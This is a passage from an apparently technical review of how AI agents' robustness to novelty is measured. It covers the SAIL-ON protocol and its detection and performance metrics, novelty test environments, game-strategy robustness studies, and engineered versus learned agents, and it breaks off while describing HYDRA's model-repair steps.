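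Training could in principle also teach an agent to avoid an unfamiliar mushroom. If the agent regularly meets species it has never seen, and some of them are deadly, avoiding whatever is unfamiliar earns more reward than guessing. The lesson would apply to any mushroom the agent recognises as new, but not to situations where it cannot walk away.

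## How robustness to novelty is measured

A test of robustness to novelty has to use a change that the agent was not prepared for. If the people who build the agent also choose the change, they may well choose one that suits their method. DARPA criticised earlier research for this in *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the call for proposals that started the SAIL-ON programme. The programme became the main attempt at a better way to test.

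### The SAIL-ON protocol

The programme selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. Agent designers knew the normal version of each domain, such as Monopoly, Angry Birds or CartPole, but not which changes the evaluators would make. Each agent also had to work in several domains, and Holder and colleagues report that by the end of the programme every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military one. This requirement favours general methods over tricks that work in only one domain.

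Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the protocol for a single trial:

1. Before the trial, the agent trains on normal tasks only.
2. The trial begins with more normal tasks, which the agent attempts once each in a fixed order.
3. At a point hidden from the agent, the evaluators switch to the changed environment, which then stays changed.
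4. After every task, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred.
5. The evaluators reset the agent to its initial state before the next trial, so that every trial tests the same agent.

A baseline agent, which is competent at the normal task but has no means of handling novelty, attempts the same tasks. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example in which a trial consists of 40 games of Monopoly and the change occurs in game 10.

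Evaluators have to hide the switch point because an agent could otherwise report the change without detecting it. In an Angry Birds experiment by Pinto and colleagues, each trial started with 10 to 20 normal levels. Designers who knew that range could program an agent to report a change at level 21 in every trial, and it would never raise a false alarm. If all the switch points in the range were equally likely, the report would come only five levels late on average, and just one of the results that Pinto and colleagues list has a shorter delay. Evaluators therefore need to hide the range as well as the exact point. Adding some trials in which nothing changes would also expose an agent that always reports a change at a fixed level.

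The separation between test designers and agent developers was incomplete. Kejriwal and Thomas ran the Monopoly tests with a simulator called GNOME and kept its evaluation novelties secret, but they published an example generator and occasionally released a few of the secret novelties so that teams could learn from them. They also relied on good faith, because an agent might detect a change from a quirk in the simulator's data instead of from the game. Their library held about 45 to 50 novelties, although DARPA had asked for unpredictable generators rather than long lists of prepared changes.

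Holder and colleagues, who include SAIL-ON's organisers, acknowledge that hiding the novelties and the schemes for generating them also makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they still consider secrecy essential. The conflict is hard to avoid because publishing a change lets outsiders repeat the experiment but also lets the next designer prepare for it. Evaluators can publish each set of changes after use, but then they have to keep inventing new ones.

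### Measuring detection

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- **Correctly detected trials (CDT)** = trials with no alarm before the change and at least one after it ÷ all trials
- **False positives (FP)** = trials with at least one alarm before the change ÷ all trials
- **Detection delay** = the average number of changed tasks that pass before the first alarm, counting only correctly detected trials

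In the remaining trials, a share of 1 − CDT − FP, the agent never reports a change.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a trial has 15 normal tasks and 100 changed ones, an agent that reports a change from the first task onward is right about 100 of the 115 tasks, an accuracy of 87%, but its CDT is zero. Pinto and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested two agents on 18 changes with 50 trials each. On one change, an agent was 93% accurate but raised a false alarm in 16% of trials.

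One weakness of CDT is that it depends on the number of normal tasks, although that number does not appear in the formula and Pinto and colleagues describe CDT as independent of it. If a detector has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each normal task, and the alarms are independent, its chance of getting through 40 normal tasks without a false alarm is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. With 15 normal tasks, the chance is 74%. To have a 90% chance with 40 tasks, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per task.

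A detector can also do well on CDT by luck. One that ignores the environment and raises an alarm at random on 2% of tasks would have a CDT of 64% over 15 normal tasks followed by 100 changed ones, because it has a 74% chance of raising no alarm before the change and an 87% chance of raising at least one after it. Its average delay would be about 34 tasks. One of the agents in the Angry Birds experiment had a CDT of 54% and a delay of 53 levels on one change, both worse than the random detector's. But that agent was clearly responding to something, because it raised no false alarms in 50 trials, while the random detector would raise one in 26% of trials. Evaluators need all three measures to distinguish such an agent from a random detector.

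Detection delay is calculated only from the trials in which an agent detects the change, which gives an advantage to agents that detect only the obvious cases. An agent that detects a change in 10 of 100 trials, after one task each time, has a shorter delay than one that detects it in all 100 after five tasks. Pinto and colleagues recommend generally preferring the agent with the higher CDT.

### Measuring performance after the change

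Two measures compare the agent's score with the baseline's. Let A be the agent's average performance and B the baseline's. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI) are

NRP = A_after / B_before

PTI = A_after / (A_after + B_after).

NRP is the agent's performance in the changed environment as a fraction of the baseline's normal performance. PTI is the agent's share of the combined score of the agent and the baseline after the change. It allows for changes that make the task harder for both, since these lower both scores. Holder and colleagues calculate each measure over all the changed tasks and over the first 10% of them. They also calculate PTI over the last 10% to measure asymptotic performance, the level at which the agent settles.

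Some invented cases show what these measures can miss:

| Case | Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copes fairly well | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Both agents almost always fail | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| The baseline always fails | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The change is harmless | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

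PTI depends only on the ratio between the two scores, so 0.67 means that the agent scored twice as much as the baseline, whether it succeeded on 60% of tasks or 2%. An agent that hardly ever succeeds gets a perfect PTI if the baseline never succeeds. In the last row, neither agent lost any performance, though the PTI of 0.50 could look like a mediocre result.

NRP has a different limitation, because it doesn't compare an agent's score after the change with its score before. An agent that scored 0.60 both before and after the change has an NRP of 0.75, and so does an agent that fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Holder and colleagues therefore expect an agent to match the baseline before the change.

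The definition of NRP also varies between publications. Pinto and colleagues originally defined it as A_after / (B_before + A_after), which gives 0.50 instead of 1 when the two scores are equal. The agent in the first row would score 0.43 on that version. One of their agents scored 0.12 on it after a change that made Angry Birds much harder, which means it earned roughly 14% of the baseline's score before the change. At the end of the trials, however, the agent's share of the two agents' combined score was 0.74, so it was earning nearly three times as much as the baseline. Both figures are needed to show that it handled a severe change fairly well.

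Pinto and colleagues measure whether an agent improves during a trial by dividing its score on the last changed tasks by the sum of its scores on the first and last changed tasks. A result well above 0.50 indicates improvement, but one near 0.50 is ambiguous because the agent may have adapted at once or not at all.

Asymptotic performance leaves out how long recovery took. The area under the success curve, one of the measures in *NovPhy*, includes it. If sᵢ is the success rate on the i-th task after the change, averaged over trials, then for n changed tasks the area is

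(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Suppose two agents drop to a success rate of 0.20 and later return to 0.80, one after 5 tasks and the other after 50. Their asymptotic performance is identical. Over 100 changed tasks, the areas are 0.77 and 0.50, but over 1,000 tasks they are 0.80 and 0.77. A slow recovery therefore lowers the area less in a longer trial, so evaluators should choose the trial length according to how many failures would be acceptable in the real task.

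None of these measures separates resilience from adaptation. Holder and colleagues found that, in SAIL-ON, performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. For example, *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports on a Monopoly agent that won 76% of normal games against three baseline agents in the programme's independent evaluation. The agent won 82% of games on one group of changes, where it detected 32% of the novelties, but 29% on another group, where it detected 48%. Running the same agent with its learning switched off would show how much of its performance came from adaptation.

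### What the test environments can change

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) and *NovelGridworlds* (Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, 2021) are simpler than the commercial games in SAIL-ON. In both, the agent moves around a small grid of squares. *NovGrid* adds changes to a standard grid world with doors and keys, while *NovelGridworlds* is a crafting game inspired by Minecraft. *NovelGym* extends the crafting game with traders and a rival agent.

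| Environment | Task | Examples of possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME | Win at Monopoly | Number and bias of the dice; colours, prices and rents of properties; length of the board |
| CartPole | Keep a pole balanced | Gravity, strength of pushes, outside forces |
| NovPhy | Destroy targets in a game like Angry Birds | All eight types of novelty, combined with physical scenarios |
| NovGrid | Reach a goal square | Which doors lock, which key opens them, whether lava is harmful, how far a step goes |
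| NovelGridworlds | Craft a bow or pogo stick | New objects such as fences, the yield of materials, the effects of actions |
| NovelGym | Craft a pogo stick | Layout, objects, recipes, available actions, costs, and combinations of these |

NovGrid comes closest to the locked door, because one of its 11 prepared changes locks a door that used to be open. But it keeps the goal, the size of the agent's input and the number of actions the same. This makes it easy to test a trained network, whose input and output sizes are fixed, but rules out new kinds of object that need their own input. Goel and colleagues found it particularly hard to add new objects to their trained agent's input, so they did not test the agent on them. NovelGym addresses this problem by automatically enlarging the network while keeping the weights it has already learned. An environment that suits one kind of agent can therefore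 exclude some of the changes that agent would handle worst.

### What decides a verdict

Two careful experiments can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent if it has more information about the change in one than in the other. DARPA let teams propose systems that needed to be told that a change had occurred, or which type might occur, although it asked them to minimise such help. In the protocol of Pinto and colleagues, agents are informed that each trial has exactly one change and that it is permanent. A robot with this information can safely treat a door that stops opening as locked for good, while a robot in a real building has to allow for somebody unlocking it later.

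The time allowed for recovery matters at least as much. SAIL-ON's agents had to respond while playing and could not go offline to retrain. NovelGym gives agents a separate phase to train in the changed environment until their performance settles, which took between about 66,000 and 854,000 steps for the harmful changes. Balloch and colleagues tested a PPO-trained agent in a grid where a different key began to open the door. The agent took around 300,000 steps to recover to a reward of about 0.8. That is some 1,200 episodes at the average length from its earlier training, so a trial with 100 changed tasks would have ended long before the agent recovered.

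An agent may also be able to bypass the change. If D1 is locked but a second door is open, a robot can succeed by trying the other door, without working out what happened. In one NovelGym test, a chest appears that contains everything the agent needs. Agents that combine planning with learning start to adapt only when an action fails. The chest causes no failures, so they follow their old plan, never use the chest, and keep a perfect success rate. NovelGym does not count the chest as a novelty for these agents and leaves their results blank, but a measure of detection would count it as a miss. Agents that kept learning saved only about three steps per task.

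A small difference in how an environment changes can determine whether the change matters. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of one colour before building on any of them. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that giving both of the most expensive properties a new colour changes almost nothing, while recolouring only one lets its owner build at once.

At the other extreme, a change can make the task impossible or leave it without a result. Kejriwal and Thomas describe a version of Monopoly in which all properties are green except two. If different players own those two, neither will usually sell, and the money that players collect on each lap keeps everyone solvent, so most such games go on forever. Evaluators then have to choose their own cut-off to calculate a win rate. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because either the agent is weak or the task has become impossible. When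 Goel and colleagues made the outer walls deadly, their trained agent never completed its task again. The best way to distinguish the two cases is to test a reference agent that knows about the change, because its score shows what is still achievable.

PTI depends on the baseline. An agent that scores 0.60 after a change gets a PTI of 0.67 against a baseline that falls to 0.30, but only 0.52 against one that falls to 0.55. Holder and colleagues specify a state-of-the-art baseline, which discourages picking a weak one, but the state of the art is not always clear. For Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues averaged three agents from past competitions because no single one was best. In Monopoly, the baselines are also the opponents, so a win rate cannot distinguish an agent's own improvement from its opponents' decline. The agent that won 76% of normal games won 94% after one group of changes, perhaps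 because the changes hurt its opponents more.

Balloch and colleagues instead compare the old policy with a random agent. They define resilience as the old policy's score in the changed environment minus the random agent's score there. Their PPO agent's resilience was 0.05. A random agent is a much lower standard than a competent baseline, but the comparison identifies cases in which the old policy has become useless.

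Finally, evaluators have to choose what to score, because an agent's reward can rise while its success at the task falls. In the crafting game of Goel and colleagues, the agent earned 10 points for each ingredient and 50 for finishing the bow, and lost 1 point per step. When they made every object yield two units instead of one, the agent's reward went up, but the share of episodes in which it finished the bow fell from 92% to 29%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the agent was hoarding ingredients, which is plausible because five extra ingredients earned as much as a bow.

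The scoring for Scenario Zero has a similar problem. Chadwick and colleagues award 1 point for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 if the target and all the aircraft survive, and 0 for a failed mission. They treat 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty and sensibly aborted, but an agent that never takes off would get the same score. So would the fixed planner that detected nothing and could no longer destroy a tougher target but lost no aircraft, provided it stayed within the time limit.

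### Predicting how hard a change will be

An agent may cope with most changes because it is robust or because the changes were easy. SAIL-ON's teams labelled novelties as easy, medium or hard, but the labels did not always match the results. For example, the Monopoly agent won 75% of games after the easy changes to how the game was represented, 78% after the medium ones and 82% after the hard ones. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because it depends so much on the agent.

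Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, separate complexity, which describes a domain's space of possibilities, from difficulty, the challenge a particular novelty poses within that space. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists regardless of the agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. They illustrate the effect of complexity with an underwater vehicle whose planning system worked in a simple simulator, where every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the situation. In the sea, readings vary constantly, so the system would keep reporting discrepancies and replanning, and the vehicle could freeze or drift off course. Its engineers solved this by grouping similar readings. The framework lists what a measure of complexity should include, but it does not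 yet yield a number that predicts how an agent will perform.

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, did produce such a number for a clone of Angry Birds. They let 50 random agents play levels with and without a change and collected the sequences of actions that solved them. Their measure rises when the change leaves fewer solutions, and when the remaining solutions are further from the old ones. They used it to sort 12 changes into three classes and then tested agents designed to handle novelty:

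| Predicted difficulty | Average pass rate after the change |
|---|---|
| Easy | 39% |
| Medium | 39% |
| Hard | 22% |

The measure distinguished the hard changes as a group but barely separated the other two classes. Individual predictions were less reliable, since two of the five medium changes caused larger drops in the pass rate than two of the three hard changes did. The method also requires playing in the changed environment, which an evaluator can do before testing an agent but the owner of a deployed robot cannot do before the change happens.

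Detection needs its own measure of difficulty, because a change can be easy to notice but hard to handle, or the reverse. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes such a measure for objects that look the same but behave differently, such as a familiar block that has become heavier. The measure is meant to separate an agent's skill at detection from how easy the change was to detect.

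### Becoming better through change

All the measures described so far count a return to normal performance, or slightly better, as success. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should go further and be antifragile, which means that adverse events make it better at handling such events, and they give the immune system as an example.

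An NRP above 1 does not show that an agent is antifragile, because the change may have made the task easier, as when an axe doubles the wood from each tree. Evaluators would need to test whether coping with one change helps the agent cope with the next. SAIL-ON's protocol cannot test this, because each trial contains a single change and the evaluators reset the agent afterwards.

To test whether experience with earlier changes helps an agent adapt to later ones, evaluators could put it through several changes without a reset, then give only the last change to a fresh copy. If the fresh copy needs 40 tasks to recover and the experienced agent needs 10, the earlier changes helped. Evaluators would have to repeat the test with the changes in different orders, since any benefit may depend on which came first. They would also have to decide how different the last change should be from the earlier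 ones. A robot that deals faster with its second locked door has improved at handling a kind of change it has met before. It would be a much stronger result if experience with a locked door helped the robot deal faster with a worn motor.

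## Fixed and adapting agents compared on the same changes

An agent may perform well after a change because its existing model or policy still works (resilience) or because it has adapted. Comparing a frozen copy of the agent with one that can adapt shows how much resilience and adaptation each contributed.

In Balloch and colleagues' test with a changed key, nearly all of the agent's recovery came from adaptation. Its old policy was barely better than random, but the agent scored 0.22 after one episode in the changed environment and one update to its network. Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that a mix of resilience and adaptation can make an agent robust. Anyone who claims that engineered agents are more robust than trained ones, or the reverse, has to specify whether they mean resilience or adaptation.

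### Thirty strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, studied only resilience. They took ready-made strategies for two games and kept the strategies fixed while changing the games. They chose fixed agents because updating a deployed system may be impossible or too slow to prevent harm.

Their first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their starting version, each player earns 6 if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 1 if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector earns 10 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator earns 0 (the "sucker's payoff", S). A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly,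 a strategy can respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Tit-for-Tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li picked 30 strategies from a public library of more than 200 and had every pair play 100 rounds, first with the original payoffs and then with each of 20 altered sets. Most are simple rules, such as always cooperating. Three are learning algorithms that adjust their play during a match, so "fixed" here means only that a strategy's rules don't change.

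The study's two measures both start from a score A(i, m), which describes how agent i did against agent m. The scores of the two players always add up to 1. For a given change:

- **Per-agent robustness** of agent i = the average of A_after(i, m) over all opponents m
- **Global impact** of the change = the average of |A_after(i, m) − A_before(i, m)| over all pairs of different agents

Robustness varied widely between strategies. The scores of the pure cooperator and the pure defector ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65 across the 20 changes, while those of Tit-for-Tat and its variants barely changed. A statistical test compared each agent's average with its original score. Of the 30 differences, 27 were significant at the 99% level and one more at the 95% level. The two that were not significant belonged to Appeaser, which switches its move whenever the opponent defects, and an adaptive version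 of Tit-for-Tat.

The changes also differed in their effect. Multiplying every payoff by 100 made no difference, as expected, while several other changes overturned the ranking. Sorting the 20 changes by who benefits when one player cooperates and the other defects accounts for the pattern:

| Who earns more when only one player defects | Number of changes | Global impact, where Kejriwal and colleagues describe it |
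|---|---|---|
| The defector, as in the original game (T > S) | 7 | Minimal (three changes) |
| Neither (T = S) | 6 | Moderate (four changes) |
| The cooperator (S > T) | 7 | High (all seven) |

The reason is that the score compares the two players with each other. They earn the same amount when they make the same choice, so only rounds with different choices affect the comparison. If T equals S, they earn the same amount in those rounds too, and every agent scores 0.5. If S exceeds T, the player who would have won each such round now loses it. Two agents that originally scored 0.7 and 0.3 would both move by 0.2 if T equals S and by 0.4 if S exceeds T.

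This also explains most of the differences between strategies. The defector does well when T is larger and badly when S is larger, and the cooperator does the opposite. Tit-for-Tat defects only in the round after its opponent has defected, so however long a match lasts, it is the only cooperator in at most one more round than it is the only defector. This keeps it almost level with every opponent. Its score stays near 0.5 whatever the payoffs are for that reason, and not because it can cope with new payoffs.

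The significance test gives little information about the size of the effects. Suppose the score is the share of rounds won, with a tie counting as half a win, and a strategy's moves do not depend on the payoffs. An agent with an original score of s would then score s under seven of the changes, 0.5 under six and 1 − s under the other seven. Its average would be 0.5, and the test statistic would have an absolute value of 5.2 for every s other than 0.5, compared with a threshold of about 2.9 for significance at the 99% level. An agent that started at 0.51 would exceed the threshold by the same margin as one that started at 0.65, so this set of changes would produce a count like 27 out of 30 for almost any group of simple strategies.

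The experiment's measures also cannot show whether fixed agents as a group get worse after a change. The two scores in each pairing add up to 1, so the average over all 30 agents is 0.5 before and after every change, and some agents can lose only if others gain. Kejriwal and colleagues nevertheless present their results as evidence that fixed strategies are fragile and that agents need to learn.

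The scores also leave out losses that both players share. Under one change, each player earns 20,000 in a round where their choices differ and 60 in a round where they match. Two agents whose choices always match would miss almost all of the available earnings, yet both would score 0.5. An agent's owner would usually care more about the missed earnings than about the tie.

### The random poker player

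The second game was two-player Texas Hold'em poker. Kejriwal and colleagues wrote ten agents and had each pair play 1,000 hands, with an agent's score being its share of all the money at the end. They then made five changes to the rules:

- The players exchange hands before showing their cards.
- The ranking of hands is shuffled, so that a high card might beat a full house.
- The ranking of individual cards is shuffled.
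- The deck contains only tens and higher cards.
- Players have fewer betting options, such as only folding or betting everything after the first three shared cards appear.

Exchanging hands had the largest global impact, about 0.09, followed by restricting the bets after the first three shared cards, at about 0.07. Two simple agents, one that keeps calling and one that keeps raising, varied most.

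The agent with the highest average robustness chose its actions at random. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a change in the rules cannot systematically harm a strategy with no pattern to disrupt. That may partly explain the result, but the random player was already winning before anything changed. In the original game, it took 76% of the money against one of the two most elaborate agents.

The other agents' rules may explain this. Six of the ten always fold after the first three shared cards if their opponent bets everything, which a random player sometimes does. The random player can then win the pot without showing its cards, and in that case a new ranking of hands makes no difference. The changes left this weakness largely intact.

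Like SAIL-ON's NRP, per-agent robustness therefore leaves out the agent's own score before the change, so an agent can rank first because it was good, or had weak opponents, all along. An agent that falls from 0.80 to 0.65 ranks above one that stays at 0.60. Kejriwal and colleagues write that a robust agent's scores should vary little and stay close to its original performance, but a ranking by average score measures neither.

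Other measures would rank the random player differently. For Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas describe a measure that reports the percentage change in an agent's win ratio, which would be −19% for the agent that falls from 0.80 to 0.65 and zero for the one that stays at 0.60. Balloch and colleagues' measure of resilience subtracts a random agent's score, so a random player's resilience is zero, and any poker agent that did worse than the random player would have negative resilience. Reporting the scores both before and after the change would let readers calculate whichever of these measures they need.

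### People and agents in Angry Birds

*NovPhy*, published as a preprint in 2023 and as a journal article in 2024, tests what an agent gains from a mechanism designed to handle novelty, which neither of the earlier games does. Its tasks use a research version of Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

The designers combined eight changes, one for each type of novelty in SAIL-ON's hierarchy, with five kinds of physical task, making 40 combinations. The player has to hit a target with one force or several, or make an object roll, fall or slide onto it. In each combination, the changed task needs a different solution from the matching normal task, and no solution avoids the effects of the change. An agent that repeats its old solution should therefore fail, so agents have much less chance of succeeding through resilience than in most tests.

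The agents included three hand-coded players from an annual Angry Birds competition. One of them, Datalab, chooses among six strategies, such as shooting at pigs or at round blocks. The agents also included two types of trained neural network, each in three versions: one frozen, one that continued its ordinary training after the change, and one with an added component, NAPPING, built for rapid adaptation. Each agent played 40 trials per combination, with 40 changed tasks in each trial.

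The 47 human volunteers had little or no experience of the game. Each played ten trials with only four changed tasks per trial. The table gives late-trial success, the share of tasks passed in the second half of the changed tasks (the last 20 for agents and the last two for people). The network is a deep Q-network (DQN).

| Change | Datalab | Network, frozen | Network, still training | Network with adaptation component | People |
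|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| An existing updraught gets stronger | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Gravity points upwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
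| The updraught becomes a downdraught | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| A storm starts after the first bird is lost | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Among the agents that could not adapt, hand-coded and trained players performed similarly. Eagle's Wing, another hand-coded player, averaged 0.13, between Datalab and the frozen network. The second type of network gave similar results to the first, averaging 0.13 when frozen and 0.45 with the adaptation component.

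Adaptation mattered much more, but ordinary training produced little of it. With the fan, continued training raised the network's success from 0.06 to 0.21, while the added component raised it to 0.73. Forty tasks are very few for a method that usually needs thousands of attempts. The new colour had the least effect on the frozen network, which suggests its policy depended more on objects' shapes and positions than on their colours.

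The storm is an exception, because neither form of adaptation improved on the frozen network. The small drop from 0.27 to 0.21 may not be meaningful, since scores varied considerably between the five kinds of task. In the rolling task, the player has to use the first bird only to set off the storm, whose wind then helps push an object far enough. An agent that looks for a successful shot each time has little reason to miss deliberately, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

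People outperformed every agent on all the changes except the magnetic objects, where both adapting networks scored slightly higher. By then the networks had practised on up to 40 changed tasks, while people had practised on four. *NovPhy* notes that the networks had not reached the human level within the first four tasks.

People also noticed the change without a false alarm in about 96% of trials, usually in the first changed task. In several combinations of change and task, players who took longer to notice the change tended to do worse. With the stronger updraught in the single-force task, their success did not depend on noticing it. The new solution needed only a slightly different angle, which players could find by correcting their aim.

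### An adapting agent with a fixed component

With the slingshot moved or gravity inverted, no artificial agent passed more than 3% of the late tasks, and the agent that reached 3% picked its shots at random. People passed more than 90%. The moved slingshot is among the easiest of the eight changes for a person, since it only requires shooting to the left instead of the right.

*NovPhy* attributes the failure to the trajectory planner that its designers supplied. In the game, an action is the point from which to release the bird. The planner calculates this point for a chosen target, assuming the slingshot's normal position and normal gravity. The adapting networks could learn to choose a different target, but they relied on the planner to turn that choice into a shot and could not revise the planner.

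With the fan, an agent can make up for a wrong trajectory by choosing a different target. This doesn't work when gravity is reversed, because the planner's calculations are then wrong for every target. Some release point may still produce a successful shot, but the learned part of the agent has no way to select it. The agent combined learned and engineered components, and it could adapt only through the learned ones.

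This explanation is plausible, but the designers did not test it by giving the same networks a planner they could revise. A different agent for the same game offers some support. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that could change the value of gravity in its model. After gravity was increased, the agent's birds fell short and its success dropped sharply. The agent then revised the value and had recovered by the 28th task, about 20 tasks after the change.

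The comparison is suggestive but inexact. Stronger gravity is a milder change than reversed gravity, and gravity was one of only three quantities that Mohan and colleagues had set up the agent to revise. An agent that could not revise the slingshot's position could have failed when the slingshot was moved, for the same reason the networks did.

### What the comparison leaves open

The trained agents in *NovPhy* had two advantages over the hand-coded ones. They practised on normal tasks of exactly the kind that appeared at the start of each trial, and the experimenters told them when the change occurred. These advantages matter more in some comparisons between agents than in others.

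The frozen network had no means of using the warning, so the warning did not affect the small gap between that network and Datalab. Practice may have shifted the gap in either direction, because it makes a policy better at the normal task but also more dependent on a solution that the change then breaks.

The comparison between the frozen network and the same network with the adaptation component is the cleanest. Both had the same practice, and the component accounts for the gap between them. But the warning matters for how well that component would work in real use, where nobody announces a change. Datalab's detector, which watches for shifts in the pass rate, correctly identified the fan in 49% of trials. If the adapting network had depended on an equally good detector, and had adapted only in those trials, its late success with the fan would have been roughly

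0.49 × 0.73 + 0.51 × 0.06 = 0.39

instead of 0.73. This is a rough estimate, since a detector also takes time to respond and a false alarm might still trigger useful learning. It suggests that much of the component's advantage depended on knowing when to start.

The comparison between Datalab and the adapting network shows the largest difference, but it is the weakest evidence about engineered and learned knowledge because the two agents differ in how they acquired their behaviour, how much they practised, whether they received a warning and whether they could adapt. The ability to adapt probably accounts for most of the gap, since removing the network's adaptation component lowered its performance almost to Datalab's level.

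*NovPhy* includes one adapting agent built from a hand-coded player, Pig Shooter, which only shoots at pigs. The agent uses Pig Shooter's strategy until the experimenters announce the change, then tries different combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works. This raised average late success from 0.01 to 0.18. However, Pig Shooter passed only 2% of tasks when the only change was a new colour, so it had probably failed most of the normal tasks too. Searching through more kinds of shot may have made the agent a better player whether or not anything had changed.

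Researchers do not appear to have published results for newer agents on these 40 combinations. *DeepPHY* (2025) tests vision-language models, which process both images and text, on Angry Birds, but it uses 34 levels from the first chapter of the commercial game instead of NovPhy's changes. NovPhy's scores are best read as a record of what agents could do in 2023. The failure caused by the supplied planner is likely to stay relevant for longer, because any agent with a component it cannot revise can fail in the same way.

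### Planners and networks, each with and without adaptation

A fair comparison of engineered and trained agents needs a fixed and an adapting version of each, four agents in all. Mohan and colleagues compared these four in a three-dimensional version of CartPole. Their planner used equations of motion written by people, while their network learned to balance the pole by reinforcement learning. Every agent performed perfectly or nearly perfectly until the cart became ten times heavier.

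| Agent | Performance just after the change | Performance later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed planner | About 40% | Stayed low |
| Adapting planner | About 40% | About 100%, in as few as six episodes |
| Frozen network | About 20% | Stayed low |
| Network that kept training | About 20% | About 40%, after hundreds of episodes |

In this comparison, the engineered agent was more resilient and adapted better. Mohan and colleagues attribute its resilience to the general form of its equations, which remain accurate enough in some situations even when one value is wrong. The planner could adapt by correcting that one value, whereas the network's knowledge of the cart's weight was spread across all its parameters.

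The planner's resilience depended on what had changed. When gravity doubled to about 20 m/s², its performance did not drop. When the pole became longer, the planner did worse at first and then largely recovered. When gravity became −40 m/s², it never recovered, probably because no agent could have controlled the cart.

The experiment favours the planner in two ways. Mohan and colleagues chose changes that they expected its repair method to handle, and the cart's mass was already on the list of values it could revise. The network had trained with only one cart. Training on carts of many masses might have let it infer the new mass from the cart's movements, much as LocoFormer learned to control unfamiliar bodies within seconds. The result therefore supports engineered equations only over a narrowly trained network, and only for changes that the equations can express.

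The time allowed for recovery matters here too. *NovelGym* compared agents that combine planning with reinforcement learning against agents that only learn. After a change involving an axe, the combined agents took about 70,000 steps to adapt, while the learners took between 114,000 and 169,000. All of them ended with success rates of at least 97%, but the learners then took less time per task by the study's measure, scoring about 62 compared with about 120 for the combined agents. A short trial would therefore favour the combined agents, while a long one that rewarded speed could favour the learners.

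Agents of the same kind also differ from each other. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) tests eleven reinforcement-learning algorithms with different ways of exploring on several changes. For one change, algorithms that had done better beforehand also tended to do better afterwards, but this pattern was not apparent when a different key began to open the door. So, as with the Atari agents, a good score in the normal environment does not reliably predict performance after a change.

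## Repairing and extending a model after a change

If a robot cannot get through door D1 because it is locked, a planner that already models locks needs only one fact changed, whereas STRIPS would first need the concept of a lock. Model repair changes values within the existing vocabulary, while model extension adds to the vocabulary. Some methods fall between the two because they add new rules that use the existing vocabulary. For example, a model that already represents keys and holding could gain a rule that the robot can go through D1 only while holding a key.

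Repair usually needs less experience, because the agent has fewer possibilities to test, but it works only if the designers' vocabulary can express the change.

### How HYDRA repairs a value

HYDRA is the architecture behind the adapting planner that recovered when its cart became ten times heavier. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* describes how it works. Engineers write its model in PDDL+, a planning language that adds events and processes to operators like those of STRIPS. In Angry Birds, a bird's flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event, and both happen whether or not the agent acts. The model also contains background assumptions that the agent cannot observe directly, such as a gravity of 9.8 m/s² or the amount of damage a pig can take. Repair changes these assumptions, in six steps:

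1. HYDRA finds a plan and simulates it in the model, which gives a sequence of expected states.
2. It carries out the plan and records the states that actually occur.
3. It calculates an inconsistency score from the differences between the two sequences.
4. If the score is below a threshold, HYDRA treats the differences as noise and keeps its model.
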